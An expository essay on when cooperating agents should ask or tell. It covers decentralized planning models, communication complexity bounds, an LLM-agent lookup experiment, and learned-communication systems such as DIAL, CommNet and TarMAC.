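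| | Only the informed robot sees the need | Only the robot that lacks the information sees the need |
|---|---|---|
| Tell | 10 | 1,000 |
| Query | 2,000 | 20 |
| Sync | 20 | 20 |

The large message counts depend on the robots needing the information without delay. In the first warehouse, A could ask every tenth step and use 200 messages, but it would learn of a fallen pallet four or five steps late on average. In the second, telling takes 1,000 messages only because B's position changes all the time. If B moved only ten times, it could report each move with 10 messages, half as many as querying would take. Asking takes fewer messages than telling when the information changes more often than anyone needs it.

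If both problems occur in one warehouse, robots that can only tell need 1,000 messages, provided each message includes both B's position and any news about pallets. Robots that can only query need 2,000, and robots that can only sync need 40. Robots that can both tell and query need 30: ten tells about pallets, and ten questions with their replies. This is a simple argument for letting agents both ask and tell. It couldn't arise in Xuan and colleagues' model, because they describe each type of communication as the only one the agents have.

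The comparison also depends on whether we count messages or exchanges. If a whole exchange counts once, however many messages it contains, then sync and the combination of tells and queries both use 20 exchanges, and the combination no longer has any advantage. Counting messages also ignores their length. In a sync, both agents send their entire local state, whereas a question can save many bits by asking only for the part that matters.

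### Why planners adopted sync

Later research on planning with communication mostly used sync. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2004) uses a model called the Dec-POMDP-Com, which adds a set of possible messages and a penalty for each message to the ordinary Dec-POMDP. The set includes a null message for silence, which has no penalty. An agent acts, then observes, then may send a message, which arrives at once.

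The definition allows one-way messages, with a penalty for each sender. But Goldman and Zilberstein analyse only what they call joint exchange, which is the same as sync. If at least one agent starts to communicate, both send, both then know the full state, and the team incurs a single penalty. They make the same choice in *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs* (2011), where agents work separately until one communicates, then plan again from the state they both know.

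They had a mathematical reason to do so. In a Dec-MDP where every message has the same price, they proved that no language does better than one in which agents simply send their observations. The two latest observations together reveal the whole state, so there is nothing to add, and sending less saves nothing. If, in addition, neither agent's actions affect the other's movements or observations, each agent can follow rules of this form:

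```
action rule:
  last synchronised state, own state, time  →  action

communication rule:
  last synchronised state, own state, time  →  send own state, or nothing
```

This language has no questions and doesn't need them, because when X sends its own position, it automatically gets Y's position back. The same message therefore works as both a tell and a query.

The short rules also make planning easier. The general Dec-MDP is NEXP-complete, and researchers generally believe that solving such problems exactly takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. With independent agents and joint exchange, the problem is NP-complete, which is still hard but much less so. Becker and colleagues give the sync protocol the credit for this. Without it, they explain, agents might have to remember every past communication, and policies would grow exponentially. (Being able to communicate doesn't make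 the worst case any easier than having no communication at all, since messages might be so expensive that agents have to plan as though they had none.)

So planners chose sync because it kept the mathematics manageable, and nobody had shown that it beats asking. They also assumed that a sync carries no larger penalty for communicating than a tell or a query. Under that assumption, a well-planned team has no reason to use anything else, because a sync gives it at least as much information and it can ignore what it doesn't need. Goldman and Zilberstein point out that their theorem fails once messages carry different penalties. A robot might then do better to send one coordinate instead of two, or just its distance from an agreed landmark. Becker and colleagues likewise warn that if partial information carries a smaller penalty, the best policy may include messages that don't synchronise the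 agents. A specific question could be worth asking under these conditions, which the sync models leave out.

### When the other agent would have told anyway

Becker and colleagues also looked at how an agent should decide whether to start a sync. They define the value of communication for agent *i* as

```
VoC = Σ P(s_j) × [ V*(s_i, s_j) − C − V(s_i, s_j) ]
```

The sum runs over the states *s_j* that the other agent might be in, weighted by how likely *i* thinks each one is. `V` is the expected reward if both agents keep their current plan, `V*` is the expected reward if they sync and make a new one, and `C` is the penalty for communicating. The six seconds robot A gained by asking about aisle 7 came from the same kind of calculation, before the penalty was subtracted.

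The formula goes wrong when an agent assumes that the other will never speak first. Becker and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, who has gone to the shop for ingredients while Bob starts cooking. Her car might have broken down or the shop might have run out, so a simple calculation would have Bob keep phoning her. He doesn't need to, because Alice would have phoned if anything had gone wrong.

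In a numerical version of the example, agent 1 collects data at a site and is equally likely to find type A or type B. Agent 2's current plan suits type A. The team earns 12 if agent 2's plan matches what agent 1 finds and 2 if it doesn't.

- If agent 1 finds B, it knows that communicating will raise the reward from 2 to 12. The value is 10 − *C*.
- Agent 2 doesn't know what agent 1 found. Half the time communicating gains 10 and half the time nothing, so the value is 5 − *C*.

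Suppose *C* is 4. Both values are positive, so agent 2 starts a sync every time, and the team ends up with 12 − 4 = 8. If agent 2 instead relies on agent 1 to report a B, they communicate only half the time and the team averages 12 − 2 = 10. Under the simple calculation, raising *C* can improve the team's result. When *C* is 4.5 the team averages 7.5, but when *C* is 5 agent 2 stops asking and the average rises to 9.5.

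Once agent 2 can count on being told about a B, it can infer A from silence, so asking gains it nothing. The value of a query therefore depends on what the other agent would have said without one. A designer who measures the benefit of queries when agents have no good way of telling will overestimate what queries would add to a system where telling works well.

But agent 2 can rely on silence only if agent 1 knows that a B would change agent 2's plan. Agent 1 knows this in the model because a central planner with a complete description of the problem computes both policies before the agents start. Agents that learn separately, or that come from different companies, may not know what the others need. Their silence may just mean that they didn't realise the information mattered.

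Waiting can save messages as well. In another of Becker and colleagues' examples, each agent may find something the other should know, agent 1 early in the run and agent 2 later. If each agent shares its finding immediately, they average one exchange per run. If agent 1 waits until the later point, a single sync can share both findings, and the average falls to half an exchange with no loss of reward.

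### Planning when to ask

Maayan Roth, Reid Simmons and Manuela Veloso developed rules for both telling and asking. In their 2005 method, as Becker and colleagues describe it, an agent communicates when it works out that its information would change what the other agent does. In their 2007 method, according to *QueryPOMDP* by Melo, Spaan and Witwicki, an agent queries another agent's local state when it needs that information to choose its own action. Melo and colleagues object that the 2007 method handles communication alongside the task instead of as part of it, so agents never weigh the downside of asking against what the answer does for the team.

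Melo and colleagues put both into one calculation. At each step an agent chooses a physical action and, separately, whether to query. A query returns the other agent's local state, or nothing if communication fails, and it reveals nothing about the asker. To plan for one agent, their method goes through these steps:

1. Solve the problem as if every agent could see the whole state. This is much easier than the real problem.
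2. Assume that the other agents will follow that solution, so that they become a predictable part of the environment.
3. What remains is a problem for one agent with incomplete information, known as a POMDP. Add the query as an action with a price.
4. Solve it with standard software, which works out when an answer is worth the price, just as it would for a sensor that takes energy to run.

Step 2 is an approximation, because the other robot can't see everything and has to ask questions of its own. Without it, X would have to model what Y believes about X's beliefs about Y, and so on indefinitely. Melo and colleagues argue that the approximation is safe enough when the agents seldom affect each other, since a robot's best move then usually doesn't depend on the other's position.

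In Melo and colleagues' main example, two robots start on opposite sides of a narrow doorway and have to swap sides without colliding in it. They held robot 2's policy fixed and recorded how often robot 1 asked for robot 2's position in each cell. With no penalty for asking and unreliable movement, robot 1 asked everywhere it went, about 7.7 times per run when summed over the cells. With a penalty of 0.3 per question, it asked only close to the doorway on its own side, about 1.3 times per run. *Exploiting Sparse Interactions for Optimizing Communication in Dec-MDPs*, a 2012 workshop version of the work, adds a case with the same penalty and perfectly reliable movement, in which robot 1 asked only about once in ten runs.

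The main experiment used eight maps, on which two robots had to reach opposite goals. Each query carried a penalty of 0.1. Queries succeeded 80% of the time in certain areas and never outside them. Reaching a goal earned a reward of 10, and being in a critical cell together carried a penalty of 20. The table gives the average reward over 100 runs, with later rewards discounted by 5% per step. The last column is for robots that could see everything without penalty.

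| Map | Planned queries | Never ask | Ask every step | See everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | 5.13 | −1.83 | 1.96 | 5.79 |
| Map 2 | 3.60 | 0.90 | 2.25 | 5.25 |
| Map 3 | 6.16 | 1.92 | 3.28 | 6.61 |
| Pentagon | 6.44 | 5.64 | 5.04 | 7.61 |
| ISR | 6.76 | 6.66 | 4.78 | 6.82 |
| MIT | 2.96 | 2.96 | 1.12 | 3.18 |
| CIT | 5.26 | 5.31 | 3.29 | 5.31 |
| SUNY | 5.33 | 5.28 | 3.30 | 5.30 |

On the three small maps, the robots often had to coordinate, and well-chosen questions closed most of the gap in score between robots that saw nothing of each other and robots that saw everything. On CIT, MIT and SUNY, they rarely met, so asking could gain them almost nothing. The planned robots did as well there as robots that never asked, while robots that asked at every step lost about 2 points. That loss almost exactly matches the total penalty for asking, since 0.1 per step, discounted by 5% per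 step, adds up to 0.1 ÷ 0.05 = 2.

Melo and colleagues also tried robots that asked every second, third or fourth step, and these too fell well short of the planned ones on the small maps. Timing isn't the only reason, because the robots also handled failed queries differently. Those on a fixed schedule acted as if the other robot didn't exist, whereas the planned ones took their uncertainty about it into account. On Map 1, the robots that asked at every step would still be more than a point behind if they got their 2 points back, so the planned robots' advantage must come partly from using the answers better or from behaving better without them.

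A further test used a standard firefighting problem in which queries carried a penalty but never returned information. The method correctly produced agents that didn't ask, and their score of −7.68 was not significantly different from the best possible score of −7.18.

None of these comparisons includes robots that tell. The results show that choosing questions carefully helps when robots can communicate only by asking, but a robot that announced "I'm about to enter the doorway" might have done just as well with fewer messages.

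Melo and colleagues give a reason why asking is preferable from the planner's point of view. In earlier work where agents learned when to send messages, a sender struggled to learn whether a message would help because the receiver's policy didn't yet use incoming messages. An agent that asks has an easier problem because it can work out what it would do with each possible answer.

The argument that queries are harder to learn than tells, because the other agent must first learn to answer, doesn't apply to QueryPOMDP. A successful query there returns the other robot's true state by design, so the only thing left to work out is when to ask. With a learned channel such as DIAL's, the reply also has to be learned through training.

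## The lookup problem: how many bits a question saves

The planning models penalise each communication regardless of its length, so they can't show how many bits a question saves. Communication complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies how many bits two parties have to exchange to work out something that depends on what both of them know. One of its basic problems, INDEX, is to look up a single entry in someone else's table.

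In the warehouse, B has a table of *K* bits, one for each aisle, with 1 for "blocked" and 0 for "clear". A needs to know whether one particular aisle is blocked, and B doesn't know which one.

### The cost of telling

In one-shot communication, B sends a single message and A has to decide on the strength of it. B can always send the whole table, which takes *K* bits. If A must never be wrong, no shorter message will do, as one can prove by counting tables:

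1. There are 2^*K* possible tables.
2. Suppose B never sends more than *K* − 1 bits. Even if it can also use every shorter message, including an empty one, it has only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(*K*−1) = 2^*K* − 1 messages to choose from.
3. There are then more tables than messages, so B must send the same message for at least two different tables.
4. Those two tables differ in at least one entry. If A needs that entry, it gets the same message in both cases and gives the same answer, which is wrong in one of them.

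The lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) prove a similar result this way and note that the argument also works for INDEX. The argument makes no assumptions about how B encodes the table, so it holds regardless of training.

Robots can often tolerate an occasional mistake. Kremer, Nisan and Ron (1999), in *On Randomized One-Round Communication Complexity*, proved that the length of B's message must still grow in proportion to *K* even if A may be wrong some small, fixed fraction of the time. The bound also applies when the robots choose their messages partly at random, and *Cores Characterize the One-Pass Streaming Complexity of CSPs* (2026) uses a version that holds even when both parties see the same random numbers.

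More exactly, the minimum is (1 − H(*p*))*K* bits, where *p* is the chance that A gets its entry right and H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). *Compression Barriers for Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) includes a short proof. Suppose each entry is an independent coin flip. Before the message, A lacks one bit of information about each entry. If A can then get any entry right with probability *p*, it lacks at most H(*p*) bits about each, so the message must have supplied at least 1 − H(*p*) bits per entry. Because the entries are independent, these amounts add up over the table, and a message can't carry more information than its length. With 64 aisles, B has to send at least 59 bits for A to be right 99% of the time and 34 bits for 90%. Nayak's *Optimal lower bounds for quantum automata and random access codes* shows that the same minimum applies even if B sends quantum bits.

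All these bounds assume that A can't predict the table. If each of the 64 aisles has only a 1% chance of being blocked, most tables are nearly all zeros, and B can use very short messages for the common ones. The table then holds about 5.2 bits of information on average, and a good code's average message length is within one bit of that. Silence could mean "clear" in the one-aisle case for the same reason.

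### The cost of asking

If A can speak first, it sends the number of its aisle, which takes log₂ *K* bits, rounded up. B replies with one bit.

| Entries in the table (*K*) | B sends the table | A asks and B replies | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1 |
| 16 | 16 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 11 |
| 64 | 64 | 6 + 1 = 7 | 57 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 10 + 1 = 11 | 1,013 |

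With two aisles, asking saves nothing, because A needs one bit to say which aisle it means, and B could have used that bit to describe the other aisle. Three aisles also give a tie. These ties depend on each entry being a single bit. If B has two reports of 100 bits each, sending both takes 200 bits, while a question from A and the one report it needs take 101.

A real message also has some fixed overhead, such as the sender's name and a label for matching replies to questions. If that adds 100 bits per message, B can send a 64-entry table in 164 bits, while asking takes 207. But with 1,024 entries, asking takes 211 bits, while sending the table takes 1,124.

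The table above covers a single lookup. If A needs several entries before anything changes, each one takes another question and reply. For 64 aisles and no overhead, nine questions with their replies take 63 bits and ten take 70, which is more than the 64 bits B would need to send every entry at once.

Not every problem has this structure. If A only needs to know whether the number of blocked aisles is odd or even, B can tell it in one bit without being asked. In the disjointness problem, by contrast, A has a list of aisles that would suit it, B has a list of clear aisles, and they want to know whether any aisle is on both. In the worst case, the number of bits they need grows in proportion to the number of aisles, however many questions they ask. Describing A's list takes about as many bits as describing B's table. Asking saves bits in INDEX because A can describe what it needs very briefly.

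One question isn't always enough. In a problem called pointer chasing, each answer determines what to look up next. Suppose A and B each hold different lists. A looks up the customer for an order, B looks up that customer's loading bay, A looks up the lorry at that bay, and B looks up the lorry's driver. Each answer serves as the next question, so if every list has 1,024 entries, the four steps take four messages of 10 bits each.

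Removing one message can greatly increase the number of bits the parties must send. Nisan and Wigderson (1993), in *Rounds in communication complexity revisited*, gave a problem that takes exponentially more bits in *k* − 1 rounds than in *k*, even when the parties can choose messages at random. A protocol that allows exactly one question and one reply may therefore be too short. For very long chains, though, Fischer, Oshman and colleagues (2025) showed in *Pointer Chasing with Unlimited Interaction* that having one round fewer makes little difference. Once the number of steps exceeds roughly the square root of the size of the lists, any method has to send nearly as many bits.

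### A test with language models

These results give the fewest bits that perfect agents could use. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) tested whether language models get the same benefit from asking.

In Chu and Shen's version of INDEX, one agent knows an error code and another has a maintenance manual that lists *K* codes, each marked 1 if the machine needs service and 0 if not. Exactly half the codes are marked 1. The reader, a third call to the same model, receives only the delivered messages and the public information, and outputs the probability that the machine needs service. They generated 50 manuals with 16 codes and 50 with 64, and picked one code at random for each. They ran every case twice, once with the code known only to the first agent and once with it known to everyone.

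In query and reply, the agent with the code sends first, and the agent with the manual then picks rows to send. A relay copies those rows in the form `E017=1`, so the second agent can choose the wrong row but can't misquote it. In the main one-shot method, an ordinary program reserves enough room for the code, then sends rows in order until the remaining room runs out.

The budget for delivered messages was 64, 256 or 1,024 tokens, the chunks of text that language models read and write. A message with two recipients counted twice. Each model call could also use up to 4,096 tokens for reasoning, which didn't count towards the budget. The main models were Qwen3.5-9B and the larger Qwen3.5-27B. With a private code and 64 tokens, they got this many of the 100 cases right:

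| Method | Qwen 9B | Qwen 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Query and reply | 100 | 100 |
| A program sends rows in order | 74 | 74 |
| The model picks rows without knowing the code | 66 | 69 |
| Discussion in turns, code holder first | 96 | 100 |

When the code was public, the program could send only the right row, which took 10 tokens. It scored 100 out of 100, the same as query and reply.

The one-shot method scored 74, but at least 45 of its correct answers were guesses. Only seven rows fitted into 64 tokens, and they included the right one in 29 of the 100 cases. Even if the reader got all 29 right, its other 45 correct answers came from the 71 cases in which it hadn't seen the row. It could guess slightly better than a coin toss because half of each manual's entries are 1s. For example, if five of the seven visible rows in a 16-row manual are 1s, only three of the remaining nine can be, so 0 is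 the better guess.

Models that chose the rows themselves did worse, mostly because they sent fewer. Their instructions suggested a maximum of five rows, and on average Qwen 9B sent 2.8 and Qwen 27B sent 4.9.

Chu and Shen's main measure is log loss, which is −ln *p* when the reader gives probability *p* to the answer that turns out to be right. A reader that is certain and correct loses nothing, and one that says 50% loses ln 2 = 0.693 nats. (A nat is a unit of information like the bit, but based on natural logarithms.) They measured how much asking reduced the loss when the code was private, then subtracted the same figure for the public code. For Qwen 27B at 64 tokens:

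```
private code:  0.484 (one-shot) − 0.000 (query and reply)  =  0.484
public code:   0.000 (one-shot) − 0.000 (query and reply)  =  0.000
contrast:      0.484 − 0.000                               =  0.484 nats
```

The subtraction matters because query and reply also uses more model calls, which might help for reasons unrelated to the question. With a public code, the question conveys nothing new, so any benefit from the extra calls alone would show up there, and none did.

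The overall contrast is about what one would expect from the missing rows. The reader hadn't seen the row in 71% of cases, and 0.71 × 0.693 = 0.492. The 95% confidence interval is 0.421 to 0.548. The contrast was larger for 64-row manuals (0.587) than for 16-row ones (0.381), where seven rows cover nearly half the table.

So the one-shot method failed because it lacked room, and the models handled the exchange well enough to get the full benefit of asking. Chu and Shen used made-up tables and a strict message format, so we don't know how often agents would do as well with ordinary documents.

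### Shorter tables and harder reading

The one-shot messages were also wasteful. A 64-row manual holds no more than 64 bits, but writing it out in entries like `E017=1` takes 460 tokens, about seven per entry. With a budget of 1,024 tokens, the whole manual fitted and the one-shot method got all 100 cases right.

A better encoding had the same effect without a larger budget. Chu and Shen had a program write the table in hexadecimal, where each digit stands for four entries, in a row order that everyone knew beforehand. A 64-row table and the private code then took 28 to 33 tokens. Qwen 27B answered all 50 cases tested at the two smaller sizes correctly, as it did with query and reply. For 16-row tables, the one-shot message took about 20 tokens and the exchange took 28, even though in theory the message needs 16 bits and the exchange only 5. As with the message headers, overhead can outweigh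 the saving from asking when the table is small.

But compression makes a message harder to read. A table of 1,024 entries took 233 to 251 tokens in hexadecimal, within the budget of 256, but the reader got 22 of 25 cases right, compared with all 25 for query and reply. To look up row 700, the reader has to find the 175th digit and take the last of its four bits. When Chu and Shen reran the same prompts with the reasoning allowance raised from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, it got all 25 right. Three errors in 25 are too few to estimate how often this would happen, but the rerun shows that the message contained the information and that the reader had trouble extracting it.

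A question can therefore save the receiver work as well as bits, since the answer arrives ready to use. But asking increased the total processing in these tests. In the 1,024-row test, query and reply used about 42,600 tokens of model processing per case, eight times as many as reading the hexadecimal table with the normal allowance. With a 64-token allowance and the smaller table sizes, Qwen 27B used about 12,200 tokens with a question and 4,700 without. Much of the extra processing came from using language models to write the question and pick the reply, while a program prepared the one-shot messages. A program could also look up the row, and an agent with a searchable database would need far less processing to find it than one that has to read the whole manual.

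### Questions that never arrive

Chu and Shen also tested Gemma-4-E4B, a model from a different family, on 50 of the private cases with 64 tokens. It got 35 right with query and reply and 37 with the one-shot program. In 32 of the 50 exchanges the reader never received the code, nearly always because the agent that knew it sent an empty message, which the rules allowed. Gemma answered correctly in all 16 cases where both the code and the right row arrived.

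Chu and Shen repeated the test three times with some randomness in the model's output. Gemma again left out the code in 26 to 35 of the 50 exchanges, and asking never produced more correct answers than the one-shot program did. An agent that ignored a question would undo the benefit of asking in the same way.

Qwen 9B had a similar problem at the larger budgets. Its code holder sent nothing in 1 of 100 cases at 64 tokens, 4 at 256 and 6 at 1,024. Across query-and-reply and discussion, all 18 of its errors came when the code was missing. In 17 of them, the reader gave a probability of 0 or 1 despite having no information about which row mattered. As a safeguard, a program could easily prevent the reader from answering until it has the question.

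### Asking for facts or for opinions

What an agent asks for also matters. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, one agent knows which of two types of connector a customer ordered, and another knows which type the warehouse delivered. Both types are equally likely. If each agent asks the other how likely it is that the order and delivery match, the correct answer is always 50%, and neither learns anything. If each asks which type the other knows about, both can tell at once whether they match.

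In a fuller version with capacity and temperature requirements, the best way of combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers out of 60 for all three models. Passing on the specifications gave 60 out of 60. Both Qwen models calculated their own probabilities exactly, so the errors came from what the messages left out.

Probabilities can be enough when each agent has separate evidence about the same thing. Suppose three agents are checking whether a machine is faulty. They all see a shared inspection that is right 75% of the time, and each has a private sensor that is right 70% of the time. If all the evidence points to a fault, each agent's odds of a fault are 3 × 7/3 = 7 to 1. Multiplying the three agents' odds gives 343 to 1, but this counts the shared inspection three times. Dividing by 3 twice removes the extra counts and gives the correct odds of about 38 to 1, or 97%.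 With this correction, the reports from both Qwen models gave the exact probability in all 32 patterns of evidence.

Chu and Shen then varied the theoretical information loss from reporting probabilities across nine settings of another task. For Qwen 27B, the measured loss stayed within 0.020 nats of the prediction. Qwen 9B's loss differed more from the prediction because the model made mistakes in estimating probabilities and reading the evidence. Asking for judgements also doesn't necessarily shorten the answers. In the machine example, the probability reports took 33.6 tokens on average, while the three sensor readings took only 24.

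Taking turns can also lower accuracy if it divides the token budget badly. When the agents discussed the fuller connector task within 64 tokens, Qwen 9B got 50 of 60 right and Qwen 27B got 53, but both got all 60 when each agent chose its facts independently. The first speaker had 21 tokens and a suggested limit of two facts, although its three relevant facts would have fitted into 19 tokens.

### When the round trip pays

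The bit counts make it possible to say when A should ask, assuming both robots know that A needs an answer (on the grid, who could see the need was often what decided the matter). Let the channel carry *r* bits per second, and let a message take *d* seconds to arrive on top of the time needed to send its bits. Asking adds one more delay of *d* but shortens the transmission, so A gets its answer sooner if:

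```
(K − ⌈log₂ K⌉ − 1) / r  >  d
```

With 1,024 aisles and a delay *d* of 0.05 seconds, asking is much faster over a slow radio link of 1,000 bits per second, because it saves about a second of transmission. At a million bits per second, asking saves only about a thousandth of a second, which is less than the delay, so A would do better to receive the whole table. How large a table must be before asking is faster therefore depends on the channel. With language models, *d* must also include the time to write a question and work out a reply, which may be far longer than the network delay.

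The formula assumes that B starts sending only when A needs the answer. If B can send the table beforehand, while the channel is idle, A doesn't have to wait. But if A has to act within *d* seconds, asking can't help, however many bits it would save.

The number of bits a question saves also depends on how private A's need is. If B can tell from A's position that A is heading for one of four aisles, B needs to describe only those four. That takes 4 bits, one more than a question and reply, even in a warehouse with 1,024 aisles. Better knowledge of what a teammate is doing can therefore make a question unnecessary. A designer who wants agents to ask less could show them more of each other's goals, if this takes fewer bits than the questions would.

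## DIAL and its successors: why learned communication mostly informs

In Chu and Shen's tests, people decided that one language model would send first and the other would reply. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) instead trained neural networks to communicate from scratch, without assigning these roles. The networks had a channel and a shared reward, and their messages acquired meaning during training. They learned to send each other information, as did most of the systems that followed.

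### How RIAL and DIAL learned a message

At each time step, an agent chooses an action and a message. The action affects the environment, while the message's only effect is that the other agents can read it at the next step. Foerster and colleagues trained the agents together, then had them act separately, connected only by their messages.

Their simpler method, reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), treats a message like any other action. Each agent's network estimates how much reward will follow each possible action and each possible message. The agent normally picks the options with the highest estimates, but 5% of the time it picks at random to keep trying alternatives. It then corrects its estimates based on the reward.

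B learns whether a message was useful only through the team's reward, which depends on what A did with it. If B sends a useful signal and A misreads it, B becomes less likely to send that signal again. So the agents have to discover the signal and its interpretation together.

Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) gives the sender much better feedback. During training, a message is a number that passes directly from one network into the other:

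1. B's network produces the number at the same time as it chooses B's action.
2. The channel adds random noise and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.
3. At the next step, A's network takes this value as an input and estimates the reward for each of A's actions.
4. The training program works out how far A's estimate was off.
5. The gradient of that error passes back through A's network, through the message and into B's network.

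With RIAL, B learns at most that a message turned out badly, whereas DIAL's gradient also shows whether the number should have been higher or lower. After training, the channel reduces each number to a single bit. The noise prepares the networks for this by drowning out small differences between numbers and pushing the networks towards two clearly separate kinds of message. Foerster and colleagues found that training didn't work well without the noise.

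One of their tasks was a riddle about prisoners. Each day, a warden picks a prisoner at random, possibly one he has picked before, and takes them to a room with a light switch. The prisoner sees the switch, may change it, and may announce that every prisoner has now been in the room. A correct announcement frees everyone and earns a reward of 1, while a false one gets everyone executed and earns −1. The switch lets each prisoner leave one bit of information for the next.

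DIAL found an optimal protocol for three prisoners and six days. From the third day on, one position of the switch means that one prisoner has been in the room, and the other means that two have. A prisoner entering for the first time changes the switch from "one" to "two". If it is already at "two", that prisoner must be the third and makes the announcement.

Every message in this protocol is a tell, and the riddle allows little else. A prisoner doesn't know who will read the switch and may never come back to see an answer. A question would also overwrite the count.

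All versions of RIAL and DIAL solved the riddle for three prisoners within 5,000 training epochs. With four prisoners, there are 4^354,288 possible joint policies, and their results differed. DIAL did best when all the agents used copies of one network. RIAL with a separate network for each agent did no better than agents that couldn't communicate.

In another task, two agents each saw a picture of a handwritten digit. They exchanged one bit per step and had to guess each other's digit at the fifth step. DIAL agents learned a binary code for the digits, while RIAL failed to learn the task. The channel ran both ways for several steps, so the agents could have asked questions, but they had nothing useful to ask because each needed the other's whole digit and four bits are enough to send it.

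### Averages and gates

*Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, 2016) introduced CommNet in the same year. Each agent has a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises what it knows. In a communication step, every agent receives the average of all the other agents' hidden states and uses it to update its own. As in DIAL, gradients flow back from receivers to senders.

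Their best-known test is a traffic junction, where cars on a grid can drive on or brake. Each car sees only the cells next to it. Without communication, the best type of network had a collision in 9.4% of runs, and CommNet brought this down to 1.6%. To find out what the cars were communicating, Sukhbaatar and colleagues ran the simulation with only two of them. Certain messages always came from a car in a certain place and coincided with the other car braking where the two might have collided, so the cars were reporting their positions. In another game, where five agents had to pull five different levers, the hidden states suggested that the agents were telling each other their identity numbers.

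*Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar, 2018) adds a gate to this design, so that at every step each agent either sends its hidden state to the others or sends nothing. The resulting model, IC3Net, also gives each agent its own reward, so it can be used to train agents that compete. When predators competed for a stationary prey, they communicated while searching and stopped once they reached it. The prey, which shared their channel, learned not to communicate.

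In the cooperative version, the predators' gates stayed open almost all the time. Singh and colleagues suggest fixing them open for such tasks, which speeds up training. The gates' behaviour fits the theory that a team should share everything when messages carry no penalty.

An IC3Net gate controls only the agent's own sending. If agent A needs information from agent B and B's gate is closed, A cannot open it directly. A can only send a message that B's network has learned to respond to by opening the gate.

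### TarMAC's queries are filters

TarMAC, which Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), in *TarMAC*, presented, has agents that compute "query" vectors, so it looks like an exception. It isn't one. Each agent broadcasts a message with two parts, a signature *k*, which indicates whom the message might concern, and a value *v*, which holds the content. Each receiver then computes a query *q* from its own hidden state and uses it to decide how much weight each message gets:

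```
score of message i for receiver j   =  (q_j · k_i) / √16
weights                             =  softmax of the scores (they add up to 1)
what receiver j takes in            =  sum of weight × v_i over all messages
```

(The 16 is the length of the signature and query vectors.)

Suppose A is heading for aisle 7, B has broadcast a report on aisle 7 and C has broadcast one on aisle 30. If B's message scores 2 against A's query and C's scores 0, their weights are 88% and 12%, leaving aside A's own message, which TarMAC also includes. If A heads for aisle 30 instead, its query changes and the weights can swap, but B and C send the same messages. If A needs a report on aisle 12 and nobody has sent one, no query can retrieve it. Because the weights must add up to 1, A gets a mixture of reports on the wrong aisles.

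The test for a question is to alter A's message and see whether B's next message changes to fit. A query in TarMAC fails this test because B never receives it. *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) says that each agent generates its query locally, and that TarMAC and CommNet both expect a message from every other agent. Filtering by query spares the receiver from interpreting an undifferentiated average, but does not reduce the number of bits sent.

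The sender has some influence too, because the weights also depend on its signature. In one run that Das and colleagues show, agent 4 is looking for something blue, and agent 2 sends its messages to every agent. When agent 2 passes a blue patch, agent 4 starts to give agent 2's messages a high weight and later reaches the patch. Agent 2's signature probably encoded the colour, and its value the location.

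| System | What an agent sends | What the receiver does with it | Rounds before each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL | A number in training, a bit afterwards | Reads it as an input at the next step | One |
| CommNet | Its hidden state | Averages all messages | One or more |
| IC3Net | Its hidden state, or nothing | Averages the messages that come through open gates | One or more |
| TarMAC | A signature and a value | Weights the messages with its own query | One or more |

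### Not enough rounds?

An obvious explanation for why the agents mostly inform is that they could not get an answer if they asked. This is true in DIAL's prisoner riddle and in a version of the digit task where both agents send one bit at the same time and then act.

An agent that sends a message at every step can ask at one step and get its answer later. If A asks at step 4, B reads the question and replies at step 5, and A has the answer at step 6. If B had told A at step 4 without being asked, A would have known at step 5. Asking takes one step longer, which matters to a car about to enter a junction but hardly matters in a long search.

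CommNet, IC3Net and TarMAC also allow several rounds of messages before each action. In CommNet's published equations, however, agents normally begin with an empty incoming message. With the two communication steps that Sukhbaatar and colleagues often used, each agent therefore receives messages from the others only once before it acts.

In TarMAC, a second round of communication raised the success rate from 84.6% to 97.1% on a hard version of the traffic junction with up to twenty cars. Making the messages longer helped far less, since messages of a single number did almost as well as messages of 64.

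The cars may have used the extra round for questions and answers, but they could equally have used it to pass on what they had just heard or to react to each other's plans. Das and colleagues looked at where cars braked and which cars got the most attention, which doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. The result does rule out a shortage of rounds as a general explanation, because here the agents had a round in which to reply.

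### Everyone talking at once

Agents can ask questions by broadcast, as the sync that Becker and colleagues built from broadcasts shows. Averaging is more of a problem. With ten cars on a CommNet channel, A's message makes up a ninth of what B receives, and B can't easily separate it from the other eight. Sukhbaatar and colleagues found that most messages in the traffic task were close to zero, and suggested that agents send little because messages can't be understood when every agent sends at once.

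Averaging makes tells harder to understand too, though some kinds remain clear. If several cars report that they are near the junction, the average still shows that the junction is busy, whereas the average of "what is in aisle 7?" and "what is in aisle 30?" is useless. But with two agents there is nothing to average, and TarMAC's weights largely solve the problem for bigger teams. DIAL and TarMAC agents could therefore have made themselves understood.

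### Credit for a question

An agent learns to send a message if training can connect the message to a better result, a problem known as credit assignment. In DIAL, the connection for a tell has one link, because B's message affects A's error directly. A question has to work through the other agent's reply:

```
tell:      effect of B's message on A's error

question:  effect of A's question on B's reply
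           × effect of B's reply on A's error
```

Early in training, both effects are small. If each is 0.1, the learning signal is 0.1 for the tell and 0.01 for the question.

Without gradients between agents, as in RIAL, the problem is worse. Suppose an agent produces each necessary behaviour by chance one time in twenty. A tell needs the right signal from B and the right response from A, so it succeeds one time in 400. Asking needs a question, a fitting reply and a sensible use of the reply, so it succeeds one time in 8,000.

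Agents are slow to learn to ask questions because two agents' habits have to change together, and the first one to change gets no reward for it. The delay before the reward is a smaller difficulty, since in the five-step digit task DIAL successfully adjusted bits that agents had sent several steps before any reward arrived.

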